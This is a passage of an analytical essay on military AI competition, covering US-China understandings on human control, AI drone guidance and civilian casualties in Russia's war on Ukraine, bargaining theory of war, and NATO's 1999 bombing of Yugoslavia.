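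The majority's fear has some basis, because a developer can change how a model behaves with an update. An army that builds its systems around one company's model therefore also depends on that company's judgement. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. That argument is good for a new purchase but weaker for a model already inside military systems.

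A supplier's policy is a weak restraint on a state. The rulings do not force Anthropic to give up its limits, but they leave the Pentagon free to find a company that has none. And a foreign government could not treat a clause in a private American contract as a promise made to it.

### China's plans for "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese official texts made much the same prediction before Hegseth did. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, states that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Theorists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe war as progressing from a mechanised stage, which relies on engines and armour, to an "informationized" stage, which relies on networks and precision weapons, and then to an "intelligentized" stage, which relies on AI. Xi Jinping's report to the Communist Party congress of 2022 called for faster development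 of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Like the American memorandum, these are statements of intent and offer little proof that AI will deliver the advantage.

The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power describe a more specific concept, multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would use large amounts of data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and networks, then strike them from several domains, such as air, sea and cyberspace. The description comes from a rival, but the concept resembles what Hegseth wants from Agent Network. Both armed forces hope to find and act on targets before the other can respond, which worsens the security dilemma.

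Purchasing records give a better idea of what the PLA does with AI than doctrine does. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a Georgetown University study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI-related equipment from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. The contracts covered uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and simulation, and many of the suppliers were young private companies rather than the old state arms makers. The estimate is now old, leaves out secret purchases, and doesn't count the same things as the Pentagon's AI research budget.

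*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese experts worried about the PLA's data, communications networks, and testing of AI systems, among other things. They may be overstating some of these problems, since an engineer who wants money for sensors has a reason to call the existing ones inadequate. But Hegseth has a similar incentive to stress danger and still claims an American lead, so both sides' accounts suggest that the United States is ahead.

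That lead seems much larger in chips than in models, where the two countries are close, at least on public tests. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026, while defending export controls, that China was "probably many years behind". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the best chip that China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent had seen few Chinese orders for it. Grantland and colleagues, however, expect the chip shortage to pass.

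The gap between the two countries is hardest to estimate in their troops' use of AI. The Kroc Institute essay mentions that the PLA has shown off four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, but observers can learn little from a display about how the software would cope with jamming or decoys. China has not fought a major war since 1979. American forces have used AI in combat, most recently against Iran, but never against an opponent as well equipped as China. Neither government can be sure who would gain more from AI in a war over Taiwan, and both can use that uncertainty to justify moving faster.

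### What the two governments have agreed

Although both governments stayed out of the February 2026 declaration, they have reached three understandings with each other that bear on military AI.

| Understanding | Text | Binding? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Similar wording in each government's own account | No | No |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Separate statements from each government | No | Partly: each can see whether the other uses it |
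| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | No joint text, and the two accounts differ | No | No |

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began poorly in Geneva in 2024. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that each side had expected a different conversation. It also argues that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which China would promise stricter safety measures in return for better chips. Ruling this out would remove the most obvious thing the United States could offer, though such a deal would be flawed because China would keep the chips even if it broke its promise.

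In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described the Biden-era understanding as "a breaking of the seal" in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). No inspector could confirm that either side is keeping the nuclear promise, because launch procedures are closely guarded secrets. But the promise may not need much checking. A mistaken launch by a machine would be a disaster for its owner too, so each side has good reason to keep a human in charge whatever the other does. The promise does not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response, and a president with minutes to decide might depend heavily on both.

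Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Interest grew in the spring of 2026, when the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, alarmed officials in both capitals. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments. Bessent described the aim as keeping such models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Both governments share that aim, and it is easier to act on than limits on their own forces.

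The September summit in Washington produced the incident channel, which both governments announced on 26 September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The channel forbids nothing, so there is little to violate. The governments would use it after something had gone wrong, for instance if an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders and its government wanted to explain before the other side retaliated. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

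The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November comes closest to a limit on military AI, but its content is the least certain of the three. Most of what is known about it comes from Bessent, who told an interviewer the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said both that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a truck to hit, while the second would allow an army to release thousands of such drones once a general had approved the offensive.

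The Chinese account does not settle which version is right. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's own proposal and does not mention military decisions. Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

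Even the stricter version would be very hard to check from outside. The looser one would require almost nothing of either side, since it would allow all seven of Hegseth's projects and intelligentized warfare as the PLA describes it. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and the competition continued. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

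Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff issues as the unfinished business for that meeting.

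## Competition between closely matched sides in Russia's war on Ukraine

The American strategy of January 2026 lacks battlefield evidence, but Russia's war on Ukraine provides it. Russia has more soldiers, missiles and heavy bombs, but the two armies are nearly equal in drones and the software that guides them, and each has had to respond to the other's improvements within months. The race argument should therefore be at least as likely to hold in this war as anywhere else.

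### How jamming led to onboard guidance

The cycle began with cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot watches the drone's video through goggles and steers it into the target by radio. If the enemy jams the signal by flooding its frequencies with noise, the pilot loses control. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, was "a bit disillusioned" because jamming was so effective, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026).

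Both armies looked for a drone that could finish its attack without a radio link to its pilot. They had been working on machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 analysis by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, then marks it. The software stores the target's image, follows the target as it moves, and steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has picked the target, and ISW judged in June 2025 that these drones could not yet tell targets apart by themselves.

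Jammers also disrupt satellite navigation, which longer-range drones need. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes how Ukraine responds to this by using an onboard camera to compare roads, rivers and contours with stored satellite images and locate the drone.

Some drones avoid jamming without AI by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, which no jammer can block. Bohdan, a drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that he expected these drones to become more common, and that the AI targeting his unit had tried was "still raw" and poor at following vehicles over rough ground. Russia has used fibre-optic drones heavily against Ukrainian supply routes, according to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Both armies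 needed to defeat jamming, and they used AI for a large share of that work because it became good enough and needs no cable.

Once drones could get through, each side needed better ways to stop them. In August 2025 Ukraine began using interceptor drones flown by human pilots against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. By June 2026 it had made dozens of AI-assisted interceptions, the first in November 2025, according to a New York Times report reposted by JL (2026). Russia has turned to faster, jet-powered drones. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of those by late September, and that President Zelensky said Russian internal documents showed a plan to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

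Defence against large numbers of fast drones also reduces the role of people. Davyd Aloian, a senior Ukrainian security official, expects that one day "only like 10 guys" will approve interceptions, after which the interceptor will fly to its target automatically (Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026)). A mistaken interception would usually destroy only an uncrewed drone, but the same arrangement would be much more dangerous for strikes on vehicles or people.

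Russia seems to have gone further. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to recognise targets on board. In flight, the drones appeared to pick their own targets and coordinate using visual markings. Bondar adds that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties.

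The V2U is still an exception. In March 2026, *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, described military AI as mainly keeping a human in the loop. Even campaigners for a ban say autonomous strikes have happened only in select instances, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The V2U also shows how hard verification would be. Technicians had to capture the drone and open it, and they could draw a conclusion because the radio was missing. A drone with a radio can also attack by itself if its software allows, and its wreckage would show much less.

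### How much the guidance improves a drone

The best-known performance figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. Soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

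Any army would find it hard to refuse a guidance module that raised a drone's hit rate from 20 to 70 percent. If the drone costs c and the module costs m, each hit costs c/0.2 = 5c without guidance and (c + m)/0.7 with it. The module saves money as long as it costs less than two and a half times as much as the drone. It also saves pilots, of whom Ukraine has too few.

But CSIS based these figures on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the results, rather than on a controlled test. It also counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success. It summarises the gain as three to four times, which fits only the upper end of the old hit rate, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 module makes a drone four times likelier to hit. This is close to the CSIS figure,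 but it is the company's claim about its own product.

Soldiers' accounts suggest that AI guidance helps, but they don't establish by how much. A pilot known as Mex said his unit would "absolutely" not have reached an apparent tank some 20 kilometres away without it, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. His enthusiasm is compatible with Bohdan's doubts, because a parked tank is an easier target than a truck bouncing across a field.

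Some claims about military AI have produced no working weapon, so a rival that believed them would have been competing against something that did not exist. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted Grom, a combat aircraft that would lead a swarm of up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. In 2024 the company was still showing only a new airframe. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had used such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

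### Production and the share of drones with AI

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. In July 2026, Zelensky said it was producing 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). By October 2026, the defence ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had ordered 5.5 times as many (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Ukraine produced an average of 300 long-range drones a day in August, with 1,000 a day planned (Militarnyi, 2026, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*). These are the Ukrainian government's own wartime figures, and they include drones of every kind, most of which may have no AI.

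The share of Ukraine's drones with AI guidance is known only for 2024, when the country began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's output. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of its 2025 drone purchases, or about a million drones. According to Axe, large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in spring 2026 on mid-range drones, which hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles away.

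A firmer figure is available for the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition with a range of over 200 kilometres. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to early September 2026. A defence source told Janes, a military intelligence publisher, that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Use of this one AI-guided drone over those three months matched the whole 2024 purchase. A Russian security source told the state agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly autonomously, but meant only that they follow programmed routes.

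### How fast each side catches up

CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks because it can collect the wreckage. Copying encrypted software takes considerably longer, though CSIS doesn't say how long. Encryption prevents theft but doesn't stop a rival from writing its own version, and much of the necessary software is public. Ukrainian engineers use open-source computer vision, and Russia builds military applications on freely available American, French and Chinese models instead of trying to develop the most advanced AI itself.

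The AI weapons in this war run on ordinary hardware. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on chips about a fourteenth as powerful as the Nvidia H200. Export controls on the most advanced chips have little effect on weapons like these. Russia has also obtained American components despite sanctions. Of the 705 AI-related components Bondar counted from Russian drones, American companies had made more than half, including 57 percent of the processors.

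The war supports the race argument for one kind of AI, guidance that keeps working despite jamming. It gives a real advantage, the enemy is developing it too, neither side could verify a promise to stop, and Ukrainians could lose their country if they fell behind. Gaining this advantage did not require a lead in the largest models. The war also doesn't show that states at peace face the same pressure, because a government that isn't under attack can wait to see whether a weapon works.

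### The spread of combat-tested systems

Other states are learning from the war. Britain has signed a deal for access to Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. A joint Ukrainian-German plant has begun making more than 5,000 long-range strike drones for Ukraine (Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026)). The Hornet munition, already used in Ukraine, flew at a US Marine exercise in California in July 2026.

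Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a similar exchange among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, which trade battlefield lessons and help each other evade sanctions. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. Iran applied lessons from the use of its Shahed designs in Ukraine to weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kempkey and colleagues also cite an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, while Bondar attributes less than 9 percent of the AI-related parts to China. Both figures could be right, because Bondar counts a narrower set of parts and classifies them by the maker's nationality, so an American chip sold by a Chinese trader would not count as Chinese.

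Kempkey and colleagues argue that any war not fought between great powers, such as Russia's war on Ukraine, speeds up the development and spread of military AI, and that this feeds an arms race between great powers that makes war between them more likely. They consider the first of these claims close to certain. Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone video, was already flagging some 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, and the war has cut development times from years to months.

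The second step is much weaker, as they acknowledge. Arms races have been associated with a markedly higher chance of war between states that were already rivals, as the United States and China are. If AI favours the attacker, or leaves leaders less time to think, a crisis between them becomes more dangerous. But the war in Ukraine may be evidence of the opposite effect, since cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive, and a technology that favours defenders gives states less reason to strike first. Great powers might also have bought most of these systems without the war.

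### Civilians between two drone forces

Civilian casualties have risen every year since 2023, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). They have risen even though near parity could protect civilians, since each side has to fear retaliation and can shoot down much of what the other sends. Interception does provide real protection, and in May 2026 Ukraine intercepted about 90 percent of one large Russian barrage of drones and missiles.

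| Period | All civilians killed | All civilians injured | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,974 | 6,651 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2,088 | 9,138 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 2,514 | 12,142 | 577 | 3,288 |
| January–October 2026 | 2,957 | 17,218 | – | – |
| October 2026 alone | 372 | 1,981 | 68 | 380 |

Short-range drones caused about 26 percent of the casualties in 2025 and 19 percent in October 2026. Long-range missiles and drones, which the monthly summary does not separate, caused 55 percent of that October's casualties (177 killed and 1,108 injured). Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, caused 18 percent.

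Nobody knows how many of these casualties involved AI. The monitors classify weapons by type and range, and a victim can rarely tell whether software guided the weapon over the last few hundred metres. In many of the best-documented cases, a person clearly made the decision to attack. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, found that operators' targeting had violated the rules of distinction and precaution, and that some attacks might be war crimes. A UN commission found that Russian drone units had chased civilians along the Dnipro River, dropped explosives on them and attacked ambulances (JURIST's *UN commission finds Russia targets Ukraine civilians using short-range drones*). Both governments deny targeting civilians. Better guidance would make operators who target civilians more dangerous, but it might also reduce harm to bystanders by helping operators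 who aim at military targets miss less often.

The figures don't show that parity itself harms civilians, because the two sides are evenly matched in only some weapons. In 2025, Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 97 percent of the casualties that the UN verified, though monitors have little access to occupied areas or Russia. Ukraine has no equally effective response to Russia's glide bombs and still depends on American Patriot missiles. Without its drones, Ukraine might have lost more territory, exposing the people there to other dangers. But parity has kept the front within reach of the same towns for years, and UN mission head Danielle Bell says that short-range drones have made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable".

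Fear of retaliation has done little to stop attacks on power supplies, which both sides carried out in October. A temporary ceasefire, explicitly agreed for the area around Oleshky in the Kherson region, was more effective. During it, monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, though mines continued to cause them.

### Why Ukraine supports some rules

Ukraine needs autonomy in its weapons as much as any state does, yet it signed the non-binding February 2026 declaration on responsible military AI. One likely reason is that the declaration requires little change, because Ukrainian forces already leave the decision to attack to a person, according to CSIS. They want to automate almost everything else, so a ban on onboard guidance or AI-assisted interceptors would restrict them much more. In 2025, Zelensky moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which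 Ukraine wanted to use.

Ukraine also has reasons to support the law of war that a stronger state might not have. Its case against Russian drone crews rests on the rule of distinction, and would be harder to make if Ukraine rejected limits on its own weapons. Ukraine also depends on European governments for money and arms, and many of them signed the same declaration. Some Ukrainians want more than a declaration, including the human rights group Truth Hounds, which has called for new regulation, alongside technical and security measures, in response to drone attacks on civilians. But Ukraine would still face the V2U if Russia refused to accept a new rule, so it has good reason to support limits on how armies use AI while refusing to give up AI guidance.

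## What a capability gap does to the chance of war and to civilians

Parity between armies doesn't necessarily keep civilians safe. In Ukraine, civilian casualties have kept rising although the two armies are nearly equal in drones. A wide capability gap may affect the chance of war differently from the number of civilians killed once a war starts. A very strong state might start more wars but kill fewer civilians in each because it wins quickly.

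### How a gap changes the decision to fight

A government considering war has to expect that some of its soldiers will die and that voters will be angry. If drones and software do the dangerous work, fewer of its soldiers die and the public objects less, which makes it easier for leaders to use force over smaller disputes and to keep fighting once they have started.

Superiority can also prevent war by giving the weaker side a reason to back down. The bargaining theory of war, which James Fearon helped to develop, explains when to expect war and when to expect a settlement. Suppose that states A and B dispute a divisible territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side suffers losses worth 10. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Both would gain more from any division that gives A between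 50 and 70 than from fighting.

If AI reduces A's cost of fighting to zero, A can expect 60 from a war, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 60 and 70. If AI also raises A's chance of winning to 90 percent, and B knows it, the range moves to between 90 and 100. A peaceful deal is still possible, but B gives up nearly everything. Whether to call this deterrence or extortion depends on who had the better claim to the territory.

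Peace also depends on both sides having similar estimates of the odds. If A believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning and B puts A's chance at only 60 percent, A demands at least 90, B offers at most 70, and they fight. In the original example, a deal was possible as long as the two estimates differed by no more than 20 points. Once A can fight without losses of its own, that limit falls to 10 points.

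AI makes it easy for states to misjudge their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often far off. Each side might therefore expect to win, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. They also raise the possibility that advanced AI could give leaders better information and make them less likely to miscalculate.

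Superior weapons should deter a rival most when the rival has seen them in action. A state that hides its best software to stop others from copying it gives up some of that deterrence.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

An expected shift in power can cause a war even if both sides judge the odds correctly. In the first example, each side's cost is 10 and A has a 60 percent chance of winning, so war now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A. Suppose A expects B's military AI to cut that chance to 30 percent within two years. B could then expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, so it would reject any settlement that gave A more than 40. If we ignore what A would hold in the meantime, A does better by attacking now.

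Both states would prefer a lasting 60 to 40 division of the territory. B may sincerely promise to respect that division, but nobody could enforce the promise once B had become stronger. In general, A is tempted to attack when the share of the territory it expects to lose (here 30) is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 20). If A can fight without loss to itself, any expected loss of territory above 10 is enough, so a technology that reduces the leading state's losses from fighting also makes preventive war more tempting.

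Rendall and colleagues apply this reasoning to a race for superintelligence, where the expected shift could be enormous. States have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons they might not do so over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over something that looks harmless. In the example, a nuclear reply might raise A's losses from war from 10 to 1,000, and no change in the odds of winning a prize worth 100 could justify that.

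They don't find these reasons fully reassuring, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could do harm, because a nuclear state that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

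For ordinary military AI, the case for preventive war looks weaker. In Ukraine, each side has responded to the other's improvements within months, which leaves too little time for one side to build a decisive lead or for the other to plan a war to prevent it. But this quick pace also gives a state with a lead a reason to use it before it disappears.

### Fewer mistakes per strike and more strikes

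Once a war has begun, faster targeting can raise the number of mistakes even if the error rate falls. An army that makes 100 strikes a day and misidentifies 5 percent of its targets makes 5 errors a day. If AI lets it make 1,000 strikes a day and misidentify only 2 percent, it makes 20 errors a day. It would have to cut its error rate to 0.5 percent to keep errors at 5 a day.

The opposite case starts with the length of the war. Suppose the enemy has 9,500 real military targets and the war ends when the army has hit them all.

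| | Slower force | Faster force |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share misidentified | 5% | 2% |
| Errors a day | 5 | 20 |
| Real targets hit a day | 95 | 980 |
| Days to hit all 9,500 | 100 | about 10 |
| Errors in the whole war | 500 | about 194 |

On these assumptions, the faster force makes fewer than half as many errors as the slower one. It loses that advantage if its war lasts longer than 25 days, and after 100 days it would have made 2,000 errors.

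How a capability gap affects civilians depends mostly on whether the stronger side runs out of targets. A navy has a fixed number of ships, but when the enemy is an armed group, software that searches faster will find more fighters, more of their houses and cars, and more people who might be couriers. An army with spare capacity may also lower its standard for what is worth striking. The stronger side's use of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran is a more direct test of whether targets run out.

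Faster targeting can also undermine the accuracy that is supposed to make up for it. If ten officers check 100 proposed strikes in an eight-hour day, they can spend 48 minutes on each. With 1,000 proposals, they have less than five minutes for each and may miss errors they would have caught before. The software's error rate in tests would then poorly predict the army's error rate in a war.

The number of errors also does not translate directly into the number of deaths. A mistaken strike may hit an empty shed or a full bus, and a strike on a correctly identified target may kill a family next door. Better software could reduce both kinds of harm, for instance by comparing hours of video to find out when a building is empty, but only if an army chooses to use it that way. An army that cares only about speed will probably use it only to strike faster.

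### When the weaker side cannot answer in kind

Morrow's study of 48 wars suggests that fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies. A wide capability gap weakens that restraint because the weaker side has no equivalent weapon. States used poison gas against opponents that had none, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan when no other country had them. A stronger state that does not fear such retaliation may still hold back out of respect for the law, its own voters or its allies, but it has lost one of its most immediate reasons to do so.

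An army that cannot survive in the open may move its fighters into towns, drop its uniforms and store its weapons in houses. Its opponent then has more trouble telling fighters from civilians and makes more mistakes, or accepts more civilian deaths for each target. Better sensors may give the weaker side more reason to hide among civilians, because they make tanks harder to hide in open fields.

The weaker side may also attack cities. If its opponent fights with drones whose operators sit hundreds of kilometres away, the weaker side may have few soldiers to target, while a city is large, close to the border and easy to hit with cheap rockets or drones. Attacks on civilians are illegal, but they may be the only way left to inflict serious losses on the stronger side. Keeping its soldiers out of reach can therefore put the stronger side's civilians in danger, and if they are attacked, its government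 will be under pressure to hit back harder.

### NATO's air war over Kosovo

NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which predates the use of modern AI, is an example of a war with almost no risk to the attacker. NATO wanted to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo without fighting a ground war. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* records that President Clinton insisted on an air-only strategy when Britain and some members of Congress urged him to prepare for ground action. The war lasted just over 11 weeks, and NATO lost nobody to enemy fire.

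A committee that advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, estimated that NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia killed about 500 civilians. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions, so this estimate amounts to about one civilian death for every 21 strike sorties. Human Rights Watch, which visited 42 of the sites, counted between 488 and 527 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. The Humanitarian Law Center's name-by-name census, *Human losses in NATO bombing of Serbia and Montenegro*, gives the lowest civilian count. It lists 450 civilians and 305 members of armed forces, or about three civilians for every two fighters.

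Critics accused NATO of protecting its pilots at the expense of people on the ground. For part of the campaign, its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of Yugoslav defences, where pilots might not be able to check a target with the naked eye. The ICTY committee found that flying high was not unlawful in itself and that modern technology had allowed NATO to distinguish its targets in "the vast majority of cases". It recommended no investigation. But the committee worked only from documents and relied heavily on NATO's press statements. It also left open the central legal question about war without risk, which is how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians.

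The deaths in Kosovo itself give the critics' charge some support. About a third of the incidents happened there, mostly in attacks on moving targets or troops in the field, and these incidents caused more than half of the deaths. On 14 April, NATO aircraft flying at 15,000 feet or higher hit vehicles carrying refugees near Djakovica and killed 70 to 75 people. Human Rights Watch suspected that altitude had kept pilots from identifying such targets properly, but found too little evidence to be sure.

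Two days earlier, a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge had hit a passenger train and killed at least ten people. The crew member guiding it on a screen about five inches wide probably had less than eight seconds to react after the train appeared, even by a critic's estimate. The aircraft then returned to attack the other end of the bridge, and its second bomb also hit the train. Supporters of military AI have in mind help such as software that watches the line for trains, which could have warned the crew before they released either bomb. The warning would have helped only if the crew had been willing to wait for the train to pass.

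The supply of targets can also grow during a war. A month into the campaign, NATO's leaders added military industry, the media and other "strategic targets" to the list. Nine of the 90 incidents came from attacks that Human Rights Watch considered illegitimate because the targets were not military, among them the Serbian state broadcaster and a heating plant. The number of incidents per strike stayed fairly constant, so more strikes brought more incidents, and both peaked at the end of May. Human Rights Watch put more weight on the choice of targets and weapons than on the number of strikes, because heavier bombing of areas that most people had left did not raise the number of deaths.

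Public criticism led to at least one limit that fear of retaliation could not have produced. After NATO cluster bombs killed civilians in the city of Nis on 7 May, the White House secretly ordered American forces to stop using cluster bombs, but British aircraft continued to drop them.

Yugoslav forces could do little to aircraft at 15,000 feet, but they could attack Albanian civilians. The Humanitarian Law Center's *Human losses during the NATO bombing* (2012) counts 9,401 people killed or missing between 24 March and 10 June, of whom NATO killed 758. Kosovo Albanian civilians made up 6,511 of the total. Attacks on them had begun before the bombing, and nobody can know how many would have died without it. But because NATO chose to stay in the air, it had no troops in Kosovo to protect the people it was fighting for.

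NATO's deadliest single strike, at Koriša, killed 77 Albanian civilians whom Serbian forces had held there overnight, according to the Humanitarian Law Center. Human Rights Watch put the deaths at 87 and found some evidence that Yugoslav forces had used the civilians as human shields. Even if they had, the law required NATO to consider the harm to them when deciding whether to attack, because a defender's violation does not remove civilians' protection.

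### What studies of earlier wars found

One campaign cannot show whether capability gaps are generally bad for civilians. Two statistical studies cover many more wars, although both are about deliberate killing rather than mistakes. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined when states targeted enemy civilians in interstate wars from 1816 to 2003. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, examined whether the laws of war protected civilians from deliberate attack in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003.

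| | Downes | Valentino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether a state targeted enemy civilians | How many civilians it killed intentionally |
| Who is included | Only states able to kill enemy civilians | All states, allowing for the balance of power |
| Linked to more killing | Long, costly wars of attrition; plans to annex territory | Attrition or counterinsurgency; long wars; expansive war aims |
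| Effect of treaties | Not among the two main causes | None found |

Downes attributes the link between attrition and the targeting of civilians to desperation. A state that is losing many soldiers without winning targets civilians to force the enemy to give up and to save its own troops. His main example is the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War. A state that wants to annex land has a different motive, and kills civilians or drives them out because they might rebel.

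These results are the best evidence against the claim that a gap harms civilians. Wars of attrition usually happen between sides close enough in strength to hold each other off, so a state with a large lead should have less reason to become desperate. Downes applies this reasoning to the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq in a later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*. Civilians died in both wars, but he argues that quick, decisive victories over much weaker opponents allowed democracies to win without deliberately targeting civilians. He doubts that such restraint would survive a war against a stronger enemy.

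The other causes in the two studies suggest the opposite, that a wide gap can put civilians in more danger. It makes conquest easier, so a government that wants its neighbour's land may be more likely to try to take it, and annexation is one of the two situations in which Downes finds that states target civilians. Counterinsurgency often follows when the weaker side loses the conventional war and refuses to surrender. Valentino and colleagues mention the Boers in South Africa, who began fighting the British in 1899 as a mobile conventional army, switched to guerrilla warfare in July 1900, and fought that way for roughly 70 percent of the war. Downes counts Britain's response among his cases of states that targeted civilians. Similarly, the 2003 invasion of Iraq took weeks, but the insurgency that followed lasted for years.

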